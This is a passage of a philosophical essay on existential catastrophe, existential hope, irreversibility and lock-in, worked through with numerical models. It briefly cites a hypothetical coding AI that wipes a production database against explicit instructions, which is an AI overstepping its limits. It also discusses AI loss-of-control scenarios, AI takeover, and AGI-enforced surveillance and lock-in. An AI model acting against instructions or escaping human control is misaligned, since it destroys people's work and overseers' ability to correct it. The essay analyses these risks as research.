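"Much more" is vague. Greaves makes it slightly more precise by requiring an increase "comparable to or greater than" the existing expected value of humanity's future. In a footnote, she credits Ord with the observation that one could instead require an increase of "many times" the existing value, and says it isn't clear which version would be more fruitful. A breakthrough that raised expected value from 20 to 60 would easily pass the first test but probably not the second. Escaping a dictatorship that had left only a 1% chance of freedom would pass both, because expected value would rise from 1 to 100.

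The most an event can add to the expected value of the future is the difference between that value and the value of the best feasible future. If the best feasible future is worth 100 and the expected value is already 80, no event can add more than 20, a quarter of the existing value. That gain is too small to be an existential win, though much could still be lost. If "comparable" means at least a doubling, a win is possible only when the expected value is no more than half the value of the best feasible future.

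A recovery is also a larger percentage change than the fall it reverses, because it starts from a lower value. Suppose a military crisis carries an even chance of killing everyone, so that expected value falls from 80 to 40 when it begins and returns to 80 when it ends peacefully. The fall is 50% but the recovery is 100%, so the end of the crisis counts as an existential win even though the world is only back where it was before the crisis. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept a similarly odd-sounding result for dictatorships, describing an escape as a gain that balances out the earlier catastrophe.

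The concept of an existential win fits badly with definitions based on potential. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, it never rises, so there could be existential catastrophes but no existential wins. Greaves still thinks a potential-based definition of eucatastrophe is possible, "though perhaps a bit more awkward".

### Past wins and possible future ones

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main historical example is the origin of life. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a million planets like the early Earth produced life, and that the future of a planet with life had an expected value of 1. Before the first cells appeared, the expected value of Earth's future was one millionth, so their appearance multiplied it by a million. But if life was almost certain to arise, the expected value was already close to 1 and the first cells added very little. Cotton-Barratt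 and Ord therefore say only that the expected value "may have become much bigger", and they count multicellular life and intelligence as eucatastrophes only to the extent that they were not inevitable.

All three are candidates for what the economist Robin Hanson called a "great filter", an improbable step on the way from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads through space. Passing a great filter is always an existential eucatastrophe, because the chance of passing it was small beforehand. Nobody was around to assess the evidence when life began, so this example is easiest to state with the objective probabilities that Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer. To use Greaves's evidential probabilities, we would have to imagine an evaluator who knew what the early Earth was like but nothing about what came later.

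Greaves adds the industrial revolution to the past examples. She suggests the successful settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as future examples.

Cotton-Barratt seems to have a stricter standard. Skoglund and elteerkers (2023) report in *Existential Hope and Existential Risk* that he has said neither successful whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) nor automating all the labour needed to keep everyone comfortable would qualify, because the effect on long-term expected value is unclear. That seems right, since an invention can transform daily life and still make good and bad futures more likely about equally.

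A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's online announcement offered an example in which an alien craft passed the solar system a few thousand years ago, and we have ten years to call it back. The aliens might destroy the Earth or raise us to their own level of civilisation. Suppose the future is worth 40 if we stay silent, and calling gives us an even chance of 0 or 100. Calling raises expected value to 50, which is too small a gain to be an existential win. But it guarantees either a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe, so existential risk and existential hope both go up.

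### Whether win and catastrophe are mirror images

In most cases, the two move in opposite directions. Greaves examines how far this goes with a simple model. Let S be some proposition about the future, for example that humanity settles space and thrives there. The future is worth much more if S is true than if it is false, and much more if S is false than if humanity goes extinct immediately. To put numbers on this, let S be worth 100, not-S 10 and extinction 0. If p is the probability of S, the expected value of the future is

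100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p.

| Probability of S | Expected value now | Change if S | Change if not-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | +85.5 (590%) | −4.5 (31%) |
| 50% | 55 | +45 (82%) | −45 (82%) |
| 95% | 95.5 | +4.5 (5%) | −85.5 (89.5%) |

If S has a 50% chance of happening, the gain from S and the loss from not-S are the same size, and both are comparable to the expected value at stake. S is then an existential eucatastrophe and not-S is an existential catastrophe, so making S more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

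This breaks down when the probability of S is close to 0% or 100%. At 95%, S is close to the status quo, so its failure would be a catastrophe, but its success would not count as a win because it would add only 4.5 to 95.5. At 5%, not-S is close to the status quo, so S would be an enormous win and its failure only a disappointment.

The catastrophe label in the lower two rows applies if a catastrophe is any event that destroys more than half of the expected value. If the threshold is 90% instead, not-S never qualifies, because the expected value is at most 100 and not-S always leaves 10. If not-S were worth only 1, it would qualify when S had an even chance, because it would destroy 98% of the expected value.

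It would also destroy 83% when S had only a 5% chance, so at the lower threshold people could correctly call the bad outcome a catastrophe even if they had considered it nearly certain. How unlikely S must be before its failure stops counting as a catastrophe therefore depends on how bad the failure would be.

None of this changes the value of increasing the probability of S. With the original numbers, each additional percentage point adds 0.9 to the expected value of the future, whether it takes p from 5% to 6% or from 95% to 96%. A donor at the top of the table would call this increasing existential hope and one at the bottom would call it reducing existential risk, but they have equally good reason to fund it if the cost is the same.

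Skoglund and elteerkers suggest that, other things being equal, work that reduces existential risk and increases existential hope should take priority over work that reduces the risk equally but does not increase hope. They therefore tentatively favour AI safety over nuclear security, since safe AI could bring much larger benefits than nuclear technology.

The S model shows how this argument could count the same benefit twice. An extra percentage point for S fits both labels but is still worth only 0.9. The argument works if there is a third possibility, such as a future much better than the one we would get by merely avoiding disaster, and the work also makes that future more likely. The comparison between AI and nuclear technology seems to assume something like this.

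### Wins depend on what people expected

A pessimist who gives S a 5% chance and an optimist who gives it 95% could live through the same history, in which S comes true and the future is worth 100. For the pessimist, expected value rises almost sevenfold, while the optimist gets roughly what they expected. Only the pessimist will call the outcome an existential win, even though both can apply the definition correctly and agree about how good the outcome is.

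One reader of the announcement took the optimist's position about our actual future, suggesting that any civilisation that avoids extinction may reach technological maturity and spread through space anyway, so there might be no existential eucatastrophes to aim for. The reader added that people developing AI should cooperate on reducing existential risk and not "all try to create personal eucatastrophes".

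Using expected value also requires someone to estimate that value. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises this objection to definitions of catastrophe and adds that, if the probabilities are subjective, bad news can itself be an existential catastrophe, such as learning that the universe is much smaller than you thought. By the same reasoning, learning that it is much larger would be an existential win, even though only our knowledge of the universe has changed.

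Cotton-Barratt and Ord chose objective probabilities partly to avoid this kind of result. When a reader of the announcement objected that objective probabilities made no sense, the reply was to imagine the probabilities that a "well-informed but not perfectly informed" external observer would assign.

Such an observer could settle the disagreement between the optimist and the pessimist, since at most one of them had the odds right. But whether an outcome counts as a win would still depend on the odds. If the observer would have given S a 95% chance all along, nobody has had an existential win, however good the future turns out to be. This is a problem for anyone who wants "existential win" to describe the quality of a future, but much less of one for someone choosing between projects, who needs to know what difference each would make.

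An existential win can also leave success very unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth 10,000 and every other future is worth 10. The expected value is about 110. An event that raised the chance from 1% to 3% would increase the expected value to about 310, a gain of nearly twice the original value, but there would still be a 97% chance of a future worth only 10.

Another reader considered the reverse case, in which an event removes a small chance of something extremely valuable, and doubted that this should count as a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom's concern about existential risk has this structure, because a small chance of colonising the galaxy may account for much of the value we could lose. People who accept this reasoning about losses should presumably accept it about gains too.

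### Whether failing to win is a catastrophe

Suppose S has a 5% chance and never comes true. Humanity ends up with a future worth 10 when one worth 100 was possible. On Greaves's test this isn't an existential catastrophe, since expected value has only fallen from 14.5 to 10. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say it is one on Bostrom's definition, because he compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so "failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself ...". Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation supports this interpretation, since it requires only that humanity never reaches technological maturity.

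Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to apply these labels only to events that happen. They think it clearer to say that a planet that stayed lifeless missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Greaves thinks one could treat space settlement the same way, so that founding the first self-sufficient settlement is a win but never founding one is not a catastrophe. She allows that an event that made settlement much less likely, such as a war that destroyed the industry needed for spaceflight, could still be a catastrophe.

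This disagreement is partly about which things should have a name, but the more important question is whether to measure a loss from what we could have had or from what we could reasonably have expected. Suppose the world's governments sign an unbreakable treaty against leaving the Earth, at a time when S has a 5% chance. The signing is certainly an event, and it reduces the value of the future from 14.5 to 10. It isn't a catastrophe on the expected value test, but it is on Bostrom's definition, because it permanently rules out most of what humanity could have become.

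Expected value seems the better guide to how much effort to spend on stopping the treaty, since the treaty removes only a 5% chance. Bostrom's comparison is more useful if S is unlikely mainly because nobody is trying to bring it about. A society that measured its losses only against its expectations could go a million years without recording a catastrophe because it expected very little.

David Manheim, who works on long-term risks at the Technion in Israel, has a similar worry. The summary of his talk in Foresight Institute's *Eucatastrophes & Dynamic Stability* quotes the 2015 definition but also warns against locking in an "existentially wasteful status quo". That warning makes most sense if we measure the status quo against what is possible.

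### Whether preparation is hope or risk reduction

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think people were pursuing existential hope before it had a name. Some try to identify and avert specific threats, which reduces existential risk, while others try to steer towards a world that is "robustly well-prepared to face whatever obstacles come", which increases existential hope. In their announcement, they give MIRI as a natural example of the first approach and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example of the second, but they add that MIRI is also pursuing existential hope if it aims to build a safe AI.

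Greaves finds the connection between preparation and eucatastrophe unclear. Preparation is in principle no more tied to achieving a eucatastrophe than to avoiding an existential catastrophe. If the obstacles ahead are further dangers of existential catastrophe, preparing for them is just an indirect way of reducing existential risk. The name of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gives her point some support.

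Under the definition, preparation can be an existential win even if all its benefit comes from reducing risk. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives the dangers ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Preparations that raised the chance of survival from 50% to 95% would increase expected value from 50 to 95. That is a gain of 90%, which is surely comparable to the expected value before the preparations. Preparations that raised the chance from 85% to 99% would add only about 16%. Both worlds would end up very safe, the second more so, but only the first would have had an existential win. Existential security, a state that humanity reaches and keeps, therefore has to be defined separately.

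Cotton-Barratt and Ord's distinction may work better as advice about where to look for projects. One argument for the distinction, made in the discussion of the announcement, was that focusing on risks draws too much attention to strategies that address them directly, when it might be better to aim at "a positive intermediate state". Greaves leaves open how many plausible eucatastrophes anyone could effectively make more likely.

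### How people have used "existential hope" since

The phrase "existential hope" attracted objections almost immediately. One commenter on *increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that it sounds like the opposite of existential despair, not of existential risk, and could add to the confusion that the word "existential" already causes. Cotton-Barratt replied that he hadn't noticed this, but didn't think it was necessarily enough reason to abandon the term.

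He explained that English has no ordinary word for the chance of something good, and that earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", which most people would take for something bad because it contains "catastrophe". Commenters proposed "x-dream", "existential opportunity" and "existential reward". He liked the connotations of "existential dream", but it doesn't sound like something you can increase or decrease.

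The commenter's worry was reasonable, since later writers have often used the phrase to mean an attitude. Beard (2025), in *Existential Hope*, addresses readers who face an "epidemic of existential anxiety". Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, describes the book's hope as coming from courage, curiosity and compassion. Someone could have plenty of this hope and still think an existential eucatastrophe very unlikely.

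The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, uses the phrase "existential hope" more than anyone else, according to Skoglund and elteerkers. elteerkers runs the institute's Existential Hope programme and is Skoglund's partner, so they are not neutral observers, but they say openly that the institute's usage is much broader than the original. The institute describes existential hope as a way of looking at the future that acknowledges the potential for positive change. The programme has a podcast and, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page, supports seven fellows each year. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, has recommended a $485,000 grant to expand the programme (Future of Life Institute, *Foresight Institute*, 2026).

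Skoglund and elteerkers think that attractive visions of the future might persuade technology enthusiasts to take the risks of technology more seriously. They acknowledge that such visions might also encourage people to develop AI faster without adequate safety measures, and that attempts to build utopias have a bad record.

The institute's website lists cryopreservation and safe fusion energy as possible eucatastrophes. Fusion could be a wonderful invention and still fall far short of the 2015 definition. If the future already has an expected value of 55, cheap clean power would have to add something like another 55, and it is hard to see how it could unless a shortage of energy was the main obstacle to a good future.

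## Irreversibility and lock-in

The tests for catastrophes and wins discussed so far depend on how much expected value an event destroys or adds, not on how long the effect lasts. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also requires the loss to be permanent. As Greaves notes, Ord intends the same requirement, although his one-line definition leaves it out. This requirement usually makes no difference, because a severe loss that lasts for all of humanity's future is bound to be large, but it does matter when a loss is enormous and temporary.

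### A temporary loss as large as extinction

Greaves calls her example "short-lived astronomical suffering". In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people whose lives are nothing but torture. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal.

Suppose the future has an expected value of 80, nearly all of it after 2200, and the victims' lives are worth −80. The sadist then reduces the expected value of the future from 80 to 0, as immediate extinction would. The event easily passes Greaves's expected value test for an existential catastrophe, even though someone born in 2300 has the same prospects as if the sadist had never existed.

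Greaves sees a reason to exclude this case, since the catastrophes people worry about would reduce welfare across humanity's whole future rather than cause a short period of misery. Adding a permanence condition would focus attention on these realistic cases. She presents this as a trade-off, because the definition would become more informative but less simple and less widely applicable. One could go further and require that the catastrophe be irreversible, or that it come from badly managed new technology.

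With this exclusion, an event as bad as extinction would no longer count as an existential catastrophe, even though anyone able to stop the sadist would have as much reason to do so as to prevent extinction. The exclusion is harmless only while such events are unrealistic, and that assumption about technology could turn out to be wrong. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about how long future institutions could last, warns that AI systems might matter morally and that mishandling them could cause huge harm. If software can suffer, it would be much easier to create an enormous number of victims quickly than it is with human bodies.

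In a footnote, Greaves points out that "permanent" is ambiguous. On one reading, we measure the value of the future from the 2020s onwards. It will then be true in 2300, and forever after, that the sadist destroyed a large fraction of that value. But nobody can change the past, so this reading makes every large loss permanent and the condition excludes nothing. On the other reading, a loss is permanent only if, for every later date, a large fraction of the value of the future *from that date onwards* is missing. Nothing is missing for dates after 2200, so the sadist's crime isn't a permanent loss.

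Requiring a loss at every later date is too strict, though. Imagine a dictatorship that rules for the first 900 million years of a billion-year future and then falls, after which humanity flourishes until the end. Nothing is missing during the last 100 million years, so the loss wouldn't count as permanent, even though the dictatorship ruined nine-tenths of that future. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses a looser condition, counting an effect as extremely persistent if we should expect it to last for "a meaningful fraction as long as civilisation lasts". This condition includes the dictatorship but still excludes the sadist.

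### How stable a permanent regime has to be

A regime must be extraordinarily stable to last for a meaningful fraction of a billion years. If its chance of ending in each century is *h*, its chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *h*)^*n*. With a 1% chance of ending per century, it has an even chance of ending within about 69 centuries, because 0.99^69 is about one half. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, or 10 million centuries, its chance of ending must be about 7 in 100 million per century.

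| Chance of ending per century | Even chance of ending within | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,900 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 690,000 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 69 million years | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 7 in 100 million | 1 billion years | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 69 billion years | 99% |

The regime in the top row would last 10,000 years on average, which is longer than recorded history but only a thousandth of one per cent of a billion years. If humanity recovered fully afterwards, the regime would have destroyed only a tiny fraction of the value of the future. Greaves's dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch, which is easy to confuse with this regime, has about a 1% chance of *ever* falling, or about 1 in a billion per century over a billion years.

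A regime is permanent if it lasts until its subjects die out, even if that takes far less than a billion years. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance per century of falling, and humanity has a 1% chance per century of going extinct under it. The regime then has an even chance of lasting until humanity goes extinct. If the extinction risk is only 0.1% per century, that chance drops to about 9%.

No government has come close to the stability these figures require. Finnveden and his co-authors mention that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and the Aztec empire about a century. The table assumes that a regime's chance of ending stays constant, but a regime might reduce it. MacAskill describes rulers who are very likely to hold power for 10 years, use that time to make a further 20 years very likely, then 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

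Twenty-seven such periods, each twice as long as the one before, would cover more than a billion years. If the rulers had a 95% chance of surviving each period, they would have a 25% chance of surviving all of them. If they had a 99% chance each time, they would have a 76% chance of surviving them all. By contrast, a regime with a 95% chance of surviving each decade would have an even chance of falling within about 135 years. So a lock-in could begin long before anyone had the means to make a regime last for a billion years.

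Uncertainty about the rate at which a regime might end also makes permanence more likely than the average rate would imply. Suppose we think a regime is equally likely to have a 1% chance of ending per century or practically no chance of ending. The average is 0.5% per century, and a regime with that rate would almost certainly end within a few thousand centuries. But the regime in this example has a 50% chance of lasting a billion years.

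Even extinction may not be a permanent loss, because another species or aliens could take our place. MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He also gives around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if nobody on Earth did. Together these leave at most about a 25% chance that it would stay empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, he says, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems. Greaves's measure of the loss excludes only alien lives that don't depend on whether humanity continues, so aliens who took our place would reduce the loss on her measure too.

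### Irreversibility as a boundary in AI policy

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use irreversibility to classify ways in which people could lose control of AI systems. A *deviation* causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and costly but still possible. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. They label the upper boundary of their scale "existential catastrophe" but say its position is only illustrative, because they found no numerical definition of the term in the literature.

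Official definitions differ on whether a loss of control has to be irreversible. According to Stix and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers only to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions could meet the European definition but not the report's, because people easily regained control.

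Stix and colleagues measure persistence by how difficult it is to interrupt the process that causes harm. They compare interrupting it to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. This differs from permanence in either of Greaves's senses. Stopping an engineered pandemic after it had killed a billion people would interrupt the harm, but civilisation might or might not recover.

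To place scenarios on its graph, the paper reviews 130 works and finds 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. It uses that estimate for both severity and persistence, which it considers roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both scales, and the graph has no place for a terrible event that ends quickly, such as Greaves's sadist, or for a mild one that lasts forever. The paper also leaves human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature, though the difference between a reversible and an irreversible loss might matter most for that outcome.

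### What "lock-in" means

Ord describes lock-in as a time when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this definition because it depends on who could make the change. For example, if a ruler creates citizens who don't want a different government, those citizens may be able to replace the government but never do it. MacAskill similarly worries about powerful people who could always change their minds but won't.

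*What is lock-in?* surveys definitions of the term. Under one of them, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill thinks definitions based on persistence can be too strict, because they can exclude a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust, where no particular state persists. They can also be too loose if they let a state change a lot and still count as persisting.

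Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at some time if its outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is several groups setting off to settle space in different directions, if nobody could coordinate them again. They worry most about *global value lock-in*, after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt values outside that set.

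Their definition counts two very different societies as locked in, a drawback they acknowledge. One has rashly imposed somebody's current best guess about how to live. The other has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

### How lock-in could work

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky listed lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century. He called his earlier discussion of it hand-wavy and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later provided one. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and examines what somebody determined to build a lasting institution could do with it.

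The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Writing does this poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understood its goals and start up a fresh copy whenever a difficult case arose. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A fresh copy would have had no time to drift from the original goals. The institution could also brief several copies differently and let them discuss the answer, in case the order of the arguments affected their judgement.

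Lock-in fails if nobody can build AI systems that reliably have the intended goals. Finnveden and his co-authors think it requires solving only a relatively easy version of this problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban faster, less reliable rivals. But even a reliable AI system has to learn about a changed world before it can make judgments about it, and learning might change its values. The institution could respond by banning the topics that caused trouble, or by stopping philosophical and technological progress altogether. If it stopped technological progress too early, it might never leave the Earth, which the ageing Sun will eventually make uninhabitable.

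Preserving goals could also fail to make early choices matter if all institutions that took philosophy seriously eventually reached much the same values, wherever they started. The paper accepts that, in that case, only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could lock in a wide variety of values.

Copying protects the stored goals against damage. If each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong answer about 0.03% of the time, and among five copies about 0.001%. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of copies, and the institution can replace damaged copies as it finds them. Computation can be protected in the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. A calculation that takes *w* operations without error correction takes a number proportional to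 *w* log *w* with it, which remains manageable for very large calculations.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy in it, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world and eventually beyond it. After that, only a global disaster or deliberate action could destroy them all. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by blocking out sunlight and killing crops, which AI systems running on nuclear power wouldn't need. It is less clear whether the copies would survive cyberattacks, since a single attack might cause worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

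Next, the institution has to enforce its goals. MacAskill describes a dominant power that trains an AGI to uphold a constitution. The power would put the AGI in charge of the government or make every military and police robot obey the constitution, and would periodically check later systems against the original AGI. This would end rulers' current dependence on soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order or join a coup.

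Finnveden and his co-authors consider assigning one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly comparable to a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost around $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. Prices have historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade, so at the fastest rate the cost would be about $2 trillion a year after ten years. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

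A regime that could design its citizens would have little need for surveillance. MacAskill expects that people under a dictatorship after AGI would mostly support it, because they would have been created to do so. Rulers could also edit their own minds so that their current convictions could not change, and if they were immortal, the regime would not face the risk of succession.

The evidence on how much immortality would contribute to lock-in is mixed. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, evidently because most lose power for other reasons.

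Enforcement fails if the regime still depends on people who might turn against it, or if other AI systems become so capable that the regime's own systems can't understand what they are doing. A dominant institution might therefore have to stay at the forefront of AI or ban AI more advanced than its own.

Foreign rivals have often ended regimes, and they can also undermine one without invading it. Caplan thinks that seeing richer and happier countries made Soviet party members lose faith in their system. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Several countries could also bind themselves with a treaty that AI systems enforced, provided each could verify what the others' systems would do. Alternatively, defence might become so much easier than attack that every power kept what it had. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but once a civilisation has made all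 the major inventions, no new weapon will upset the balance.

This fails if somebody invents a decisive weapon before then, or if a rival alien civilisation arrives. Finnveden and his co-authors think alien civilisations are the most likely threat to an otherwise stable society over billions of years. According to the models they cite, we will probably not meet any for billions of years, so a lock-in lasting millions of years would be safe from them.

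Early claims on space could produce lock-in without anyone planning it. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If settled star systems are easy to defend, the groups that arrive first keep them indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction would favour whoever is richest. A carefully designed rule could still be bad, and would be just as hard to correct.

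The outcome would be much less fixed if attackers could take star systems from their owners. Trade and gifts could also change who owns them, though MacAskill thinks the original distribution would still have a strong influence. Ownership alone doesn't determine what the owners will want in a million years, so settlers would also need some way of preserving their values to fix that.

Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside interference by alien civilisations. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, because such a society could simply stagnate. They are judging what is feasible and say little about whether anybody would choose such stability. They allow that almost nobody might want to build an institution they couldn't later change.

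### Whether lock-in changes the expected value of the future

MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have lasting effects. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to his essays, accepts that such effects could be extremely persistent. But it objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that they would *predictably* change the expected value of the future, since reducing the range of possible futures might leave the average much the same.

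The link between variance and expected value weakens this objection. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, its expected value is 50 and its variance is 2,500. An event that settles which it will be reduces the variance to 0 and moves the expected value 50 points up or down. More generally, if the original probabilities already allowed for the event, the expected fall in variance equals the variance of the new expected value. In this example, an expected fall of a third, or about 833, corresponds to a typical change in expected value of about 29 points, the square root of 833. So if MacAskill is right about the variance, the expected value is likely to change substantially.

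The objection still applies to predicting whether expected value will rise or fall. MacAskill gives some reasons to expect dictatorship to lower it. People who seize supreme power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. The effect of immortality or early claims on space is harder to predict, because both mainly preserve whatever values powerful people already have.

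MacAskill also argues that anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run is already comparing civilisations, since AI systems would probably build their own. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but refuse to say whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China. This is a fair point about consistency, but someone could still find the comparison with AI much easier.

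### Good, bad and open-ended lock-in

Locking something in can be a catastrophe, an improvement or close to neutral, depending on what it is and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that, without any deliberate lock-in, the future has a 50% chance of being worth 100, a 20% chance of being worth 50 and a 30% chance of being worth 0, which gives an expected value of 60. Locking in a bad regime would make the future worth 0, and locking in a good but imperfect one would make it worth 70. A third option is to lock in only protections against takeovers, which leaves people free to change everything else. If these protections reduced the chance of the worst outcome to 10% and added 10 percentage points to each of the others, the expected value would be 75.

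| What people lock in | Expected value of the future | Best future still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 |
| A bad regime | 0 | 0 |
| A good but imperfect regime | 70 | 70 |
| Only the protections | 75 | 100 |

The bad regime is an existential catastrophe on every definition that isn't limited to extinction. The imperfect regime is harder to classify because it raises expected value but rules out the best 30% of what humanity could have had. If the future would otherwise have an expected value of 30, locking in the imperfect regime would more than double it and count as an existential eucatastrophe, but if the expected value were already 90, the same regime would be a considerable loss.

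The protections do best here only because they are assumed to work and have no drawbacks. If they prevented just a tenth of the bad outcomes, expected value would rise by about 2 points, and the imperfect regime would be better on average. Anyone who still preferred the protections would be giving extra weight to keeping the best futures achievable.

Finnveden and his co-authors are sympathetic to such protections. They suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, a government that nobody could overthrow by force might still lose an election. They also refer to Ord's idea that we should lock in the minimisation of lock-in itself.

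### Whether early lock-in of values is always a catastrophe

The case against locking in any values early starts from the likelihood that our present values contain serious mistakes. People have usually been unable to make their mistakes last. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's view that science progresses as older generations die and newer ones with better ideas replace them, and suggests that the same may be true of morality. If people could live forever, or design descendants who agreed with them, this source of correction would disappear, and the mistakes might last as long as civilisation does.

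This is a good reason to delay, but it doesn't show that every early lock-in would be a catastrophe. For that to be true, the mistakes would have to remove most of the future's value, and a society that remained open would have to be likely to correct them. A permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation also locks in a value, but it probably rules out very little that anyone will later want. The argument is strongest against a detailed code that settles how everyone must live.

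The opposing argument is that a good future can't last without some lock-in. Suppose an open society has a 1% chance per century of falling into a permanently bad regime and a 2% chance of settling permanently into a good one. It will almost certainly end up in one or the other, with a one in three chance of the bad one. Protections that cut the risk of the bad regime to 0.1% per century would reduce the chance of ending up there to about 5%. If the society instead tried to stay open for a billion years, it would need to cut that risk to about 7 in 100 million per century to have an even chance of avoiding a bad lock-in.

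Finnveden and his co-authors argue that if a society ever reaches a position from which every bad stable state is permanently very unlikely, it has already stabilised something. This seems right, and it means that an existential win in the demanding sense, a secure and flourishing state, has to include some lock-in. But the society doesn't therefore have to settle its values early. It needs to make certain disasters very unlikely, but it can leave most other questions open. It can also increase its stability gradually, starting with protections that last for decades and adding longer ones as people become more confident about what they want.

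Almost any regime could describe its own lock-in as a protection. MacAskill points out that refusing to lock in your values can seem morally reckless if fascists might take over later, and that a fascist would feel the same about communism or liberal democracy. Keeping a constitution open to revision might also require some of the same surveillance and enforcement as keeping a dictator in power. One practical test of a protection is whether the people who set it up could lose power under it.

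## How good a surviving future must be

*Maxipok* is Bostrom's rule that altruists should maximise the probability of an OK outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his earlier argument that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for risk-neutral people who want to maximise total welfare. Under maxipok, every future that isn't a catastrophe is equally a success, whether it is barely good enough or the best humanity could have had.

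If humanity permanently settles into a mediocre society worth 40 when the best feasible future is worth 100, the loss is 60%. That is a catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss and an OK outcome if it is 90%. Greaves's test instead measures the loss against prior expectations.

Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem for maxipok, because each threshold leads to a different mistake. Here are two invented choices, with extinction worth 0 and losses measured the same way.

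| Option | Expected value | Chance of an OK outcome (90% threshold) | Chance of an OK outcome (50% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First choice:* 90% chance of 40, otherwise extinction | 36 | 90% | 0 |
| *First choice:* 80% chance of 100, otherwise extinction | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| *Second choice:* 45 for certain | 45 | 100% | 0 |
| *Second choice:* 10% chance of 100, otherwise extinction | 10 | 10% | 10% |

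If the threshold is 90%, someone following maxipok would pick the first option in the first choice, even though the alternative has more than twice the expected value. If the threshold is 50%, they would give up a guaranteed 45 in the second choice for an option with a 90% chance of extinction.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

In *Better Futures*, a Forethought essay series, MacAskill (with Fin Moorhouse on two of the essays) separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. If failing to survive is worth about 0, the expected value of the future is surviving multiplied by flourishing.

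MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 0.8 for surviving and 0.1 for flourishing.

| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Flourishing doubles | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Flourishing becomes perfect | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |

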